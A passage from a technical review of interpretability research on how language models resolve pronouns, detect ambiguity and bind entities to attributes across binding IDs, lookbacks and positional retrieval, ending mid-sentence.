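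Linguists and psychologists have long disagreed about when people form such groups. *Free the Plural* (2020) explains that some think a reader forms the group immediately, while others think the reader forms it only when a pronoun requires it. The patching results for Qwen3-1.7B favor the first view, at least for two people joined by "and".

### Beyond two people joined by "and"

The selection, formation and interpretation heads have similar attention patterns in a second template, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at". Dang and colleagues also found comparable heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium. All three models are very small by current standards, and no one has yet looked for the circuit in a large one. Dang and colleagues don't explain what the feed-forward blocks do, although changing a late one strongly affected the probability of the plural pronoun.

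Every plural in the study is a single noun phrase with two members, but many plurals in ordinary text are harder to resolve. *Free the Plural* gives the example "Michael met Peter and Maria in the pub. They had a great time." "They" can mean all three people, or Peter and Maria, but not Michael and Maria. If "watched" replaces "met", readers tend to prefer Peter and Maria. A head would have to include or exclude Michael depending on the verb, and some weight on his name would not show whether the head had included him.

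### A group or an unresolved choice

Even with two people, divided attention can mean two things. A head that attends to both Mary and her sister may be picking out the pair, in which case the right pronoun is "them". The split may also mean that the model hasn't determined which of the two women John waved at, and then the pronoun should be "her".

The same attention weights, and therefore the same attention plot, can favor either pronoun. Suppose a head gives 0.4 to "Mary" and 0.5 to "sister". If each position represents one woman and adds 4 logits per unit of weight to "her", then "her" gains 3.6 and "them" gains nothing. If the "sister" position instead represents the pair and adds 6 logits per unit to "them", then "them" gains 3.0 and "her" only 1.6.

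Attention weights alone therefore can't show whether the model represents a group or an unresolved choice between two people. The patching results are better evidence that Qwen3-1.7B represents a group, since they depend on what the heads copy from "sister". Pairs of different gender could provide another test. After "Mary and her brother", an unresolved choice should make both "her" and "him" more likely, while a group should make "them" more likely. The dataset includes such pairs, but the intervention measure tracks only the probability of the plural pronoun.

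### Ambiguous pronouns in models' answers

A model that left a reference unresolved might still give a confident answer. Early tests suggested models were poor at recognizing ambiguity of any kind. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether a sentence may have a certain meaning and whether it can only have that meaning. For 76% of pairs of readings, GPT-4 accepted both that the sentence may mean each one and that it can only mean each one.

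They also tested whether models keep several readings open without being asked. If d is a clear rewrite of an ambiguous sentence a, and c is a continuation that the model generates from d, the cost of the ambiguity is the average of

log P(c | d) − log P(c | a).

A low score for a reading means that the model still expects text that fits it. FLAN-T5 ranked all the true readings above an altered sentence in 81.0% of cases, against 32.8% by chance, although people judged none of its written explanations of the readings correct. This suggests that a model can allow for several meanings in its predictions without being able to state them. But coreference made up only about 2.9% of the ambiguous examples, so the study provides little evidence about pronouns.

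Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, tested how models interpret ambiguous pronouns. In "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", the word "it" could refer to the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. People tend to choose the train. When Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B had to pick a referent from a list, they usually chose one of the two parts and almost never "any of the above". Yet when asked whether "it" was ambiguous, both models answered yes every time. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of clear sentences, so the yes answers weren't simply a habit of agreeing.

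The same models didn't use the joined object consistently. When the sentence stopped after "sent the", Qwen2.5-7B gave the whole a probability of 0.191 and the more likely of the two parts 0.059. With "detached" as the earlier verb, the probabilities were 0.045 and 0.206, so the verb changed which object was more likely to come next. But when asked to list the possible referents of "it", the models mentioned the whole in only about 11% of cases. Aya-Expanse-8B accepted the whole as a referent about as often after "detached", when the two parts no longer formed one, as when they were joined. The researchers did not give people these prompts, so it is unclear how consistent human answers would be.

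Larger models also had trouble judging whether a singular pronoun clearly refers to one person. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 962 sentences whose meaning favors one person and 968 that leave the choice open, such as "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter". The table gives the percentage of clear sentences the models answered correctly and the percentage of ambiguous ones they identified as ambiguous.

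| Prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, clear | Llama 3.1 70B, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.3 | 3.7 | 87.7 | 22.9 |
| Option to answer "Ambiguous" | 86.2 | 5.5 | 41.9 | 83.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with that option | 42.9 | 75.2 | 17.1 | 93.3 |

Both models could do either task fairly well, but no prompt made them good at both. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, showed the same pattern. People scored 76.8% and 78.5%, but they were scored more leniently. They could answer "probably Ruth", which counted as correct in a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an unclear one. The prompts in the table didn't give the models this middle option. Newer models may balance the two tasks better.

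A model may name both candidates in its answer without having noticed the ambiguity. In *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), a conversation mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks "Why can it fly?" The five models tested tended to explain one flying thing or cover all possible referents, and seldom asked which one the user meant. Ellinger and Groh count an explanation of both the owl and the helicopter as correct, which is reasonable for a helpful reply. But such a reply treats "it" almost as if it were "they", so we can't tell from it whether the model had found two competing referents or just a set of things to explain.

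Looking at the activations avoids some of these problems. *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on models' hidden states could reliably separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, even though most of the models struggled to do so when asked. This shows that the information can be read from the hidden states, but not that the models use it.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, went further by changing the activations. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites to get a direction, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. This shifted the models' judgments of ambiguity more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, though the effect was weak. They derived directions only for pragmatic, lexical, scopal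 and syntactic ambiguity, because each of the other kinds had fewer than 15 validation examples. No one has yet run this test on pronouns with two possible antecedents, or checked whether such a direction differs from the one that marks Mary and her sister as a pair.

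## Finding the right object among two to seven boxes

In a common test of entity tracking, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. For example, it reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and five more similar clauses, then has to complete "Box F contains the". All seven objects are candidates. The clauses differ only in the object and the letter, so the clues that help with pronouns, such as gender and grammar, don't help here.

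Kim and Schuster introduced the boxes task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023) to measure how well models track entities, without examining how they do it. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses the same task. The model reads what seven boxes contain, then reads up to 12 operations that change the contents, and must then state what is in each box. Transformers had limited success, and training on code helped significantly. The abstract format may understate models' ability. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), which uses more natural stories, models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, and people were far from perfect.

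If no operation affects a box, the model only has to copy the right object from the first description. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), earlier studies of the mechanism in full-sized models left out changes of state, so the rest of this section covers objects that stay where they are.

### Why matching words is not enough

An induction head can't find the apple by itself. At the "F" in the question, it would copy the comma that followed the earlier "F". At the final "the", it would find a different object after each earlier "the". If the model then chose at random among the seven objects, it would be right 14% of the time.

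The letter F comes after "apple", so the residual stream at "apple" can't contain it, and a head that attends to "apple" must match on something else. The model needs a code that it can attach to "apple" before the letter appears and recover from the letter afterwards.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed such a code. On their account, the model attaches the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of each pair in the text. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves whatever shares its tag. They tested this mainly in LLaMA-30B, using passages such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand.

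They first replaced the activations at "France" with those of the first country in a passage about different people, and kept the other tokens' activations fixed. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital, so the link can't depend on the country's activations containing the name "Alice". Those activations seem to contain a tag that matches whichever person comes first.

Feng and Steinhardt then asked whether the tag is a vector that the model simply adds to the rest. If so, the activation of a country a in pair k is

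activation(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the tag. They took the average difference between second countries and first countries over 500 samples. The countries themselves average out, which leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this vector to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap the tags but keep the countries in place, so that the model puts Alice in Bangkok. The same operation works on the names. The table gives the share of answers that still match the original passage.

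| Tags swapped on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both restored the original answers. General damage to the activations would not cancel out like this. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

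With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt shifted each tag one place along. The answers moved with the tags on most tasks, and more reliably in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also erased the tags from three-pair passages about capitals, which reduced accuracy to about the chance level of 0.33. Accuracy rose to 0.80 when they added tags from a task about fruits and to 0.71 with tags from one about colored shapes, compared with 0.88 for the capitals' own tags. It rose to only 0.47 with tags from a task based on biographies. Much of the tag is therefore independent of the subject matter. The model doesn't use this mechanism for every task, since it linked the pairs more directly in one question-answering task.

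Another experiment bears on whether a head can tell candidates apart when their codes are similar. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs artificial tags and varied the distance between the tags. The model answered accurately when the tags were far apart, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close. This is what we would expect if overlapping tags made the head split its weight evenly between the two countries. But a model that gave the same country for both questions would also be right half the time, so the figure doesn't establish an even split.

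The order of the pairs matters, but their exact positions don't. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position codes that attention heads use, so that the two names or the two countries appeared to trade places, and the answers hardly changed. The model had already attached the tags while reading the passage, and this intervention didn't change them.

### The path to the value fetchers

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that use such information in Llama-7B. Their prompts listed seven boxes labeled with random letters and mentioned each object before its box. With the opposite order, as in "Box F contains the apple", the model could have searched for the longest matching phrase and copied the next word.

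Using path patching on 300 prompts, they found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. (A few heads belong to more than one group, and the total counts them each time.)

| Group | Heads | Attends from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the list | collect information from the clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | find the object's place in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | final "the" | bring that place to the last token |
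| Value fetchers | 40 | final "the" | attend to "apple" and copy it |

The "F" in the list comes at the end of its clause, so that position can hold both the letter and the clause's place in the list. The position detectors copy this information to the "F" in the question, and the position transmitters carry it to the final "the", where it becomes part of the value fetchers' query. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small also pass on a position, but it is the position of a name to avoid.

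To check what each group carries, Prakash and colleagues patched heads between two prompts. In the first, a document is in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the second, a book is in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. If heads from the second prompt carry the object, patching them into the first should produce "computer". If they carry its place in the list, the answer should be "cross", the third object. A search for heads with these effects found the object effect in all 40 value fetchers, and the place effect in 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters. The structure readers showed neither effect clearly, so their name is based on their attention patterns.

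### What position leaves unexplained

Llama-7B answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly. When Prakash and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, accuracy was still 66%. The circuit's faithfulness, which is its accuracy divided by the full model's, was therefore 1.00. Random circuits of the same size almost never answered correctly. However, the circuit and the full model could fail on different prompts, because faithfulness compares only their overall accuracy.

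The circuit is also incomplete. Without the 40 value fetchers, the full model was still right 19% of the time, but the isolated circuit never was. Without the position transmitters, the full model was right 23% of the time and the circuit 2%. Other heads must either help with the task or take over when the main ones are removed, as the backup name movers do.

Perfect faithfulness shows only that these heads are enough to produce the answers, not that position explains them. Prakash and colleagues therefore tested what "position" means by changing the wording of the source prompt, patching only the position transmitters, and counting how often the model gave the object their hypothesis predicted. The table shows six of the eleven changes.

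| Change to the source prompt | Predicted object given |
|---|---|
| Extra words between object and box | 0.38 |
| Extra text before the list | 0.35 |
| Extra clause at the start | 0.25 |
| Three more boxes named before the right clause | 0.20 |
| "is not in Box G" instead of "is in Box G" | 0.18 |
| Box named before the object | 0.16 |

Chance is 0.14. Extra words did less harm than extra clauses or boxes, so the heads probably count object–box pairs rather than tokens. The low score for "is not in" suggests that the meaning of the clause matters too.

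Even in the best case, the model gave some other answer 62% of the time. Its own errors explain part of this gap, since it is right only 66% of the time without any patching, but 38% is less than three fifths of 66%. The patch changed only a few heads, so some of the remainder may come from positional information that reaches the value fetchers by other routes. The model could also be using a different kind of retrieval. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for the middle items of longer lists.

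### Why Llama-7B chooses the wrong object

Prakash and colleagues say the value fetchers attend mainly to the correct object, but they don't report how much weight the other six receive. A comparison with fine-tuned models provides indirect evidence. Further training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the boxes task from 66% to 82%. The researchers patched the outputs of a fine-tuned model's position transmitters into the original Llama-7B on the same prompts, which improved its accuracy substantially.

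The result is consistent with split attention, since weaker positional information would reduce the value fetchers' margins and leave more weight on the wrong objects. Patching the value fetchers helped more, raising accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. But their output already includes the benefit of better positional information, so this result doesn't show that they copy any better.

Other errors come from heads that make the answers worse. The arithmetic-trained Goat-7B has a larger circuit of 175 heads. When Prakash and colleagues kept only these heads in the original Llama-7B, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. They suspect that some of the other heads lower the probability of the right object, as the negative name movers do for "Mary".

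The label "value fetcher" may also be too simple. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built automated systems that used Claude Opus 4.1 to re-examine the circuit. Several of the heads did not consistently match the 2024 description. Some of the researchers who chose the label also worked on the 2026 study.

### Addresses, pointers and payloads

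*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) later described the same kind of retrieval in more general terms. The study tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two other models on stories about two people. For instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

In a process called a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and when they match, it copies the payload to the later token. An induction circuit, by contrast, copies information about a token only to the next token, not to the later token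 that does the retrieving.

The information that the model copies here is an ordering ID, a code for "first" or "second". Each person, object and drink gets one. Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. In the binding lookback, the pointer consists of the ordering IDs for Carla and the cup. It matches the address at "coffee", and the payload is the drink's own ordering ID, "second".
2. In the answer lookback, "second" becomes the pointer. It matches the same token again, and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

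Prakash and colleagues tested this with another story, in which Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle, and the answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activation at the final colon from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the final token already held the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either story. At those layers, the final token must hold a pointer that the model has not yet followed.

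This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because the hypothesis predicted a specific answer that was otherwise unlikely. The researchers used only 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, each with two people, so we can learn little from the results about how lookbacks fail.

A second lookup could reduce the effect of a split in the first. Suppose the binding lookback gives 0.7 of its weight to the second drink and 0.3 to the first, so the pointer mixes "second" and "first" in those proportions. If a pure pointer gives its match a margin of 10 in the answer lookback, the mixture gives "coffee" a margin of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. With two candidates, that margin gives "coffee" 0.98 of the weight. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out the rescaling that models apply between layers. A researcher who looked only at the first lookup would see a substantial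 split that hardly affects the answer.

### A grid of entities and relations

People usually have more than one attribute, so an order code for the person can't be enough to identify a particular one. In one passage, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, a model has to select both the right man and the right relation.

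*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B arrange such facts in a grid. One direction in the activations gives the order of the people and another gives the order of the relations. Phoenix is in cell (1, 1), Perm in (1, 2), Austin in (2, 1) and Berlin in (2, 2). Their earlier paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), reported a simpler version, where a small set of directions encoded order alone and controlled which attribute went with which entity.

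To find the grid, they fitted a linear model that predicts the two numbers from the activation at each attribute. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit in the middle layers. They then moved the activation of "Berlin" to many points on the grid and asked the model where Jose lives. The logit of "Berlin" was highest inside its own cell and fell gradually as the activation moved away. Shifting the attribute activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while random directions had little or no effect.

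Dai and colleagues also changed which cell the question pointed to. Their prompts gave one example and asked for another, as in "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where "Perm" indicates the relation and "Jose" the person. When they shifted the code at the example to the next relation, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the attribute in the neighboring cell rose.

The grid reflects more than order, which could make some candidates easier to confuse. In one passage, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. "Coach" and "editor" had similar codes within the grid's directions, as did "guard" and "student". A query for Bob's job might therefore give "coach" a smaller margin over "editor" than over "guard". An experiment would have to measure the errors or the attention to confirm this.

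It is less clear how far different topics share the same grid. Directions that Dai and colleagues learned on one topic often predicted the cells poorly on another. The fit improved when they shifted the activations by the average difference between the two topics. But their formula shifts each cell separately, moving its average onto that of its counterpart, which would improve the fit even if the two grids had little in common. The passages were also synthetic, and the researchers did not identify which heads create the codes.

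### Learning to bind

None of these studies explains how a model learns to bind. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on a task where they could watch this happen. Each program had 16 variable assignments, and the model had to give the value of one variable. In a shorter version, "k = 2, j = k, w = j", the model would find the value of w by going from w to j to k to 2. The full programs also contained chains that led to other numbers, which the model had to ignore.

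Training went through three phases. At first the model learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, but the model was mostly giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This works fairly well because long chains tend to start early in the program. Much later, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually above 99.9%, whichever line the answer was on.

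To see how the final model follows a chain of assignments, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activations one at a time. In most programs, the number moved from one variable to the next. Different heads in layers 6 to 9 handled successive steps there, and heads in layer 11 then moved the number to the output. In Llama-7B, by contrast, the value fetchers copy "apple" directly from its own token. A chain of assignments requires more steps because the queried variable may never appear next to the number.

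The model kept using its early shortcut for longer chains that began on the first line, sending that line's number to the end of the program in the first layers. A shortcut that favors one position can therefore make a model's answer weak or wrong, even if the mechanism that follows the chain would have found the right answer. In the middle phase, over 90% of answers were correct when the number was on the first line, so a researcher who tested only such programs could mistake this accuracy for successful binding.

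### Two entities at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that a single token can carry information about both the current entity and the one before it, whereas the tokens discussed so far each held information about one entity or pair. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the tokens of the second sentence encode both Bob's trait and Alice's, in different directions of the residual stream. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

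They discovered the slots in Qwen3-32B using 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Every character has one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, which the description implies over four sentences. A probe tried to read the traits of all the characters so far from the activation h at the end of each sentence. It contained several classifiers Wₖ, one for each possible slot, and a router R for each character that decided how much to rely on each classifier:

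α = softmax(R·h)

prediction = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖ·h)

A probe with one classifier was right 29.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% for two classifiers and 56.3% for four. The size of this gain suggests that Qwen encodes "Alice is tall" differently at different points in the text. One classifier specialized in the current character and another in the previous one, and their weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11). Characters further back were harder to read, except for the first.

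To find out which slots the model uses, Bogdan and Lindsey patched activations in shorter lists of six characters, with 200 lists for each question. They changed either the sentence about the relevant character or the next sentence, whose prior-entity slot holds the same information.

| Question | Effect of patching the character's own sentence | Effect of patching the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
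| Who came after Alice? | Large | Clear, mainly through the keys |
| Is anyone tall? | Large | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Large | None |

A head can find who came after Alice by attending to a token whose prior-entity slot holds Alice, just as an induction head attends to a token that followed "Aunt". The prior-entity slot also helps with comparisons. When Bogdan and Lindsey adjusted it at the input to the feed-forward blocks to represent the character before cool Bob as uncool, the model became more likely to report a conflict between neighboring characters. But when asked directly who is tall, the model used only the current-entity slot, although the probe could find the answer in both slots.

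Some sentences seem to require two links at the same token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", "food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Bogdan and Lindsey made 400 questions from 100 such passages, and asked models which of the two objects a person prepares or consumes. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, also made frequent mistakes. A model could score 75% by storing one link for each object and guessing the other, so that score would not count as success. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right most consistently.

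Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can hold its own link. Bogdan and Lindsey take this as evidence that storing two links at one token is the problem. But the second comparison replaces an unusual construction with a common one, so some of the errors may come from parsing. The researchers did not examine the models' internal activity on this task, and it is unknown how the successful models solve it.

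If the explanation is right, the keys at "food" and "drinks" would be nearly the same, because both tokens come after Alice, Bob, "prepares" and "consumes". Unless the model also records which person goes with which verb, a query for what Alice prepares would match both objects equally well. A head would then split its weight between them because their keys overlap, even though the text is unambiguous and has only two candidates.

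A head that divides its weight among several tokens may still put most of it on one entity. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its weight to each of "Alice", "is", "tall" and the period after them, and 0.2 to "Bob". Alice's sentence gets 0.8 of the weight, but an analyst who compared only the two names would conclude that Alice and Bob were tied. Feng and Steinhardt had to allow for something similar in their swaps, because the token after a name also carried the name's binding information.

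The weight on Bob's sentence is also hard to interpret without knowing the question. A head may attend to that sentence for what it encodes about Alice if the question is who came after her, but if the question is whether anyone is tall, the model uses almost none of that information, even when the weight is the same.

Attention concentrated on one token can also hide a split between candidate answers. If the model is asked who prepares the food, a head could give 0.9 of its weight to "food" and retrieve information about both Alice and Bob from that token. The model would then still have two candidates, which the attention plot would not show.

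## Twenty similar entities in one context

With seven boxes, an object's place in the list explained only part of how Llama-7B chose its answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models on longer lists, with up to 20 clauses, to find out what else the models rely on. Each clause contains an entity group, a set of two or three entities that belong together, such as Ann and ale in "Ann loves ale". No entity appears in more than one group, so every question has exactly one right answer.

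They conclude that models combine three mechanisms to find the answer. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, the lexical mechanism uses the entity named in the question, and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer's token.

### One patch, three answers

In an ordinary run all three mechanisms lead to the same entity, so the answer doesn't show which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of texts that pull them apart. This is their example:

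| | Base text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

They then carry out an interchange intervention, copying the residual stream at the last token of the source run into the base run. There are four possible results:

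- If the copied activation means "the second group", the model answers "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the base text.
- If it means "Ann", the model answers "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base text.
- If it points to the token "pie", the model answers "pie", although in the base text it is Pete who loves pie.
- If the patch has no effect, the model answers "tea".

The patch has to come from the right layer. In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the last token gathers information about which entity to retrieve, and soon afterwards it holds the retrieved entity itself. For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last layer before this change.

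### When the answer comes before the entity in the question

Suppose the question about the base text is "Who loves tea?" A lexical match would need the token "Tim" to carry the information that Tim's clause mentions tea. But "tea" comes after "Tim", so the information can't be there, just as "apple" couldn't contain the letter of its box. Retrieval by position is one way around it, and the reflexive mechanism is another. It takes three steps:

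1. As the model reads "tea" in the list, it copies a pointer to "Tim" onto that token.
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, a head attends to the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
3. The pointer moves to the last token and becomes part of a query that matches "Tim", so a head can copy the name.

The pointer is called "reflexive" because it starts at the answer's token and leads back to it. It is a lookback whose address comes from the answer itself.

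The Ann example can't establish that such a pointer exists, because "pie" is also the right answer to the source question and the patch might have carried the finished answer across. To rule this out, the researchers changed the source text so that its answer was a word missing from the base text, such as "cod". A finished answer would still make the model say "cod", but a pointer would not, because the base text has no "cod" to point to. The model did not say "cod" when they patched the chosen layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The second result shows that the model can name an entity missing from the text.

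The lexical mechanism failed in the same way when the source question named a person who was missing from the base text. In both cases the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the indicated place.

### The middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did the boxes task and a task about a music festival, with sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano". Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more tasks, on subjects such as chemistry experiments and Python dictionaries. These two models were also given lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups.

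The pattern is much the same everywhere. If the patched position is the first or last of 20, the model nearly always gives the entity at that position. In the middle of the list, the positional mechanism accounts for only about 20% of the answers. A random choice among 20 groups would give 5%, so the position code still has a weak effect there.

Which mechanism takes over depends on where the answer appears in its clause. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, as we would expect from the "Who loves tea?" problem, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when it comes last. When the answer is in the middle of a three-entity clause, the model uses both.

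Some answers match none of the three predictions. These cluster around the patched position and become rarer with distance, so a patch that indicates the tenth group is more likely to produce an answer from the ninth or eleventh group than from the third. The average logits also fall with distance from the patched position. The positional mechanism raises the logits of several entities near the position it indicates, while the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the logit of a single entity.

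Retrieval by position weakens in the middle of longer lists, which could be due to either the larger number of entities or the extra tokens. The researchers therefore padded the shorter lists with filler until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The padding made little difference, so the number of entities matters more than the amount of text. The results also held when the wording varied ("is stored in box A", "ended up in box A"). In the Qwen family, larger models used position somewhat more successfully.

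The scattered answers come from a conflict that the patch creates and the original text doesn't contain. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two was stronger, the model consistently gave the entity they both indicated. Without any intervention, the model's accuracy in their knockout tests on boxes was 98%. A poor position code does little harm as long as another mechanism points clearly to the same group.

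### Why neighboring positions are hard to separate

Positional retrieval could fail in the middle of a list because the model's codes for those positions are too similar. To check, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read a group's position from the hidden states, both at the entity tokens and at the last token. They used lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the middle ones overlapped substantially, and the overlap increased with list length.

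This affects both sides of an attention score, since heads compute keys from the entity tokens and the query from the last token. But a classifier reads the whole hidden state, while a head reads only a part selected by training. The overlap makes small margins likely, but their size has to be measured separately.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) mapped the codes more closely in shorter lists. Zhou asked Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B about different facts in the same list and recorded how the activation at the last token changed. Averaged over many lists, the change from a question about the first fact to one about the second gives a vector that means roughly "move from first to second". Zhou then added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen switched to the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of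 the same length almost never had this effect.

The vectors follow the order of the facts, not of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact, and the activation for a question about her was nearly always closer to the average for second facts than for third facts. Changing the token distances with filler text didn't make the vectors encode distance either. Prakash and colleagues found similar evidence in Llama-7B, where extra words did less harm than extra boxes.

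In lists of eight facts, the gaps between consecutive position codes get smaller along the list. The last gap was 0.44 times as long as the first in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. Zhou also compared each code's distance from its nearest neighbor with how often the vectors could steer a model to that fact. After Zhou removed differences between the models, this distance explained 82% of the variance in steering success across 54 codes.

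A simple calculation shows why spacing would matter. Suppose the activation lands near the right code but with random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, and the model retrieves the fact with the nearest code. If the closest rival is at distance d, the model goes wrong whenever the noise towards that rival is greater than d/2. The probability of a right answer is therefore at most

1 − P(Z > d / 2σ),

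where Z is a standard normal variable. At a distance of 4σ this limit is 0.98, and at 2σ it falls to 0.84. Nothing in the argument involves the softmax. The codes alone can produce errors that land on neighboring facts.

Crowding does not fully explain why the last groups are easy again. Zhou found that a fact's code hardly moves when later facts are deleted, so crowding depends on how many facts came before, and the end of the list should be the worst place. Still, steering improved slightly for the last fact in eight of nine tests, perhaps partly because that fact has a neighbor on only one side. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a much stronger recovery at the end of 20 groups, which suggests that models also mark the end of a list in some other way.

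### Blocking the routes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used attention knockout to find out how the information travels. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the boxes task. Before any blocking, its accuracy was 98%.

| Attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the last token to the entity in the question | 37% |
| From the last token to that entity and the token after it | 8% |
| From the entity in the question to the same entity in the list and the token after it (answer comes first) | 6% |
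| From the entity in the question to the answer in the list (answer comes second) | 86% |
| From the entity in the question to every entity in the list (answer comes second) | 90% |

The first two rows show that the last token depends on information gathered at the question's entity, and that some of this information has moved to the next token. The third row fits the reflexive mechanism, which has to fetch its pointer from the list. However, the positional mechanism also needs information from the list to determine which position to look up, so blocking this route probably disables both. The layers provide better evidence for a separate pointer. Blocking was most effective in layers 8 to 12, and swapping activations at the entity tokens located the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12 and the positional and lexical signals in layers 12 to 19.

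In the last row, which is the most informative about position, the entity in the question can't attend to any entity in the list. Gemma is still right 90% of the time when the answer comes second, so the entity's name is almost enough by itself. Gemma is unlikely to be looking up the group's place, unless the place reaches the entity in the question through punctuation or other words.

Blocking every entity does less harm than blocking only the right answer, possibly because blocking only the right box shifts part of its weight to the wrong boxes. The four-point difference could also be noise.

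### A mixture of three terms

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that predicts the model's preferences from the three indicated positions. Trinley and colleagues later adapted it to pronouns. For a list of n groups, let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The score of the candidate in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r].

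N is the height at i of a normal curve (a Gaussian) centered on p, and the brackets are 1 or 0, as in the pronoun formula. The lexical and reflexive terms thus each raise one candidate, while the positional term also raises its neighbors. The width of the curve changes along the list according to

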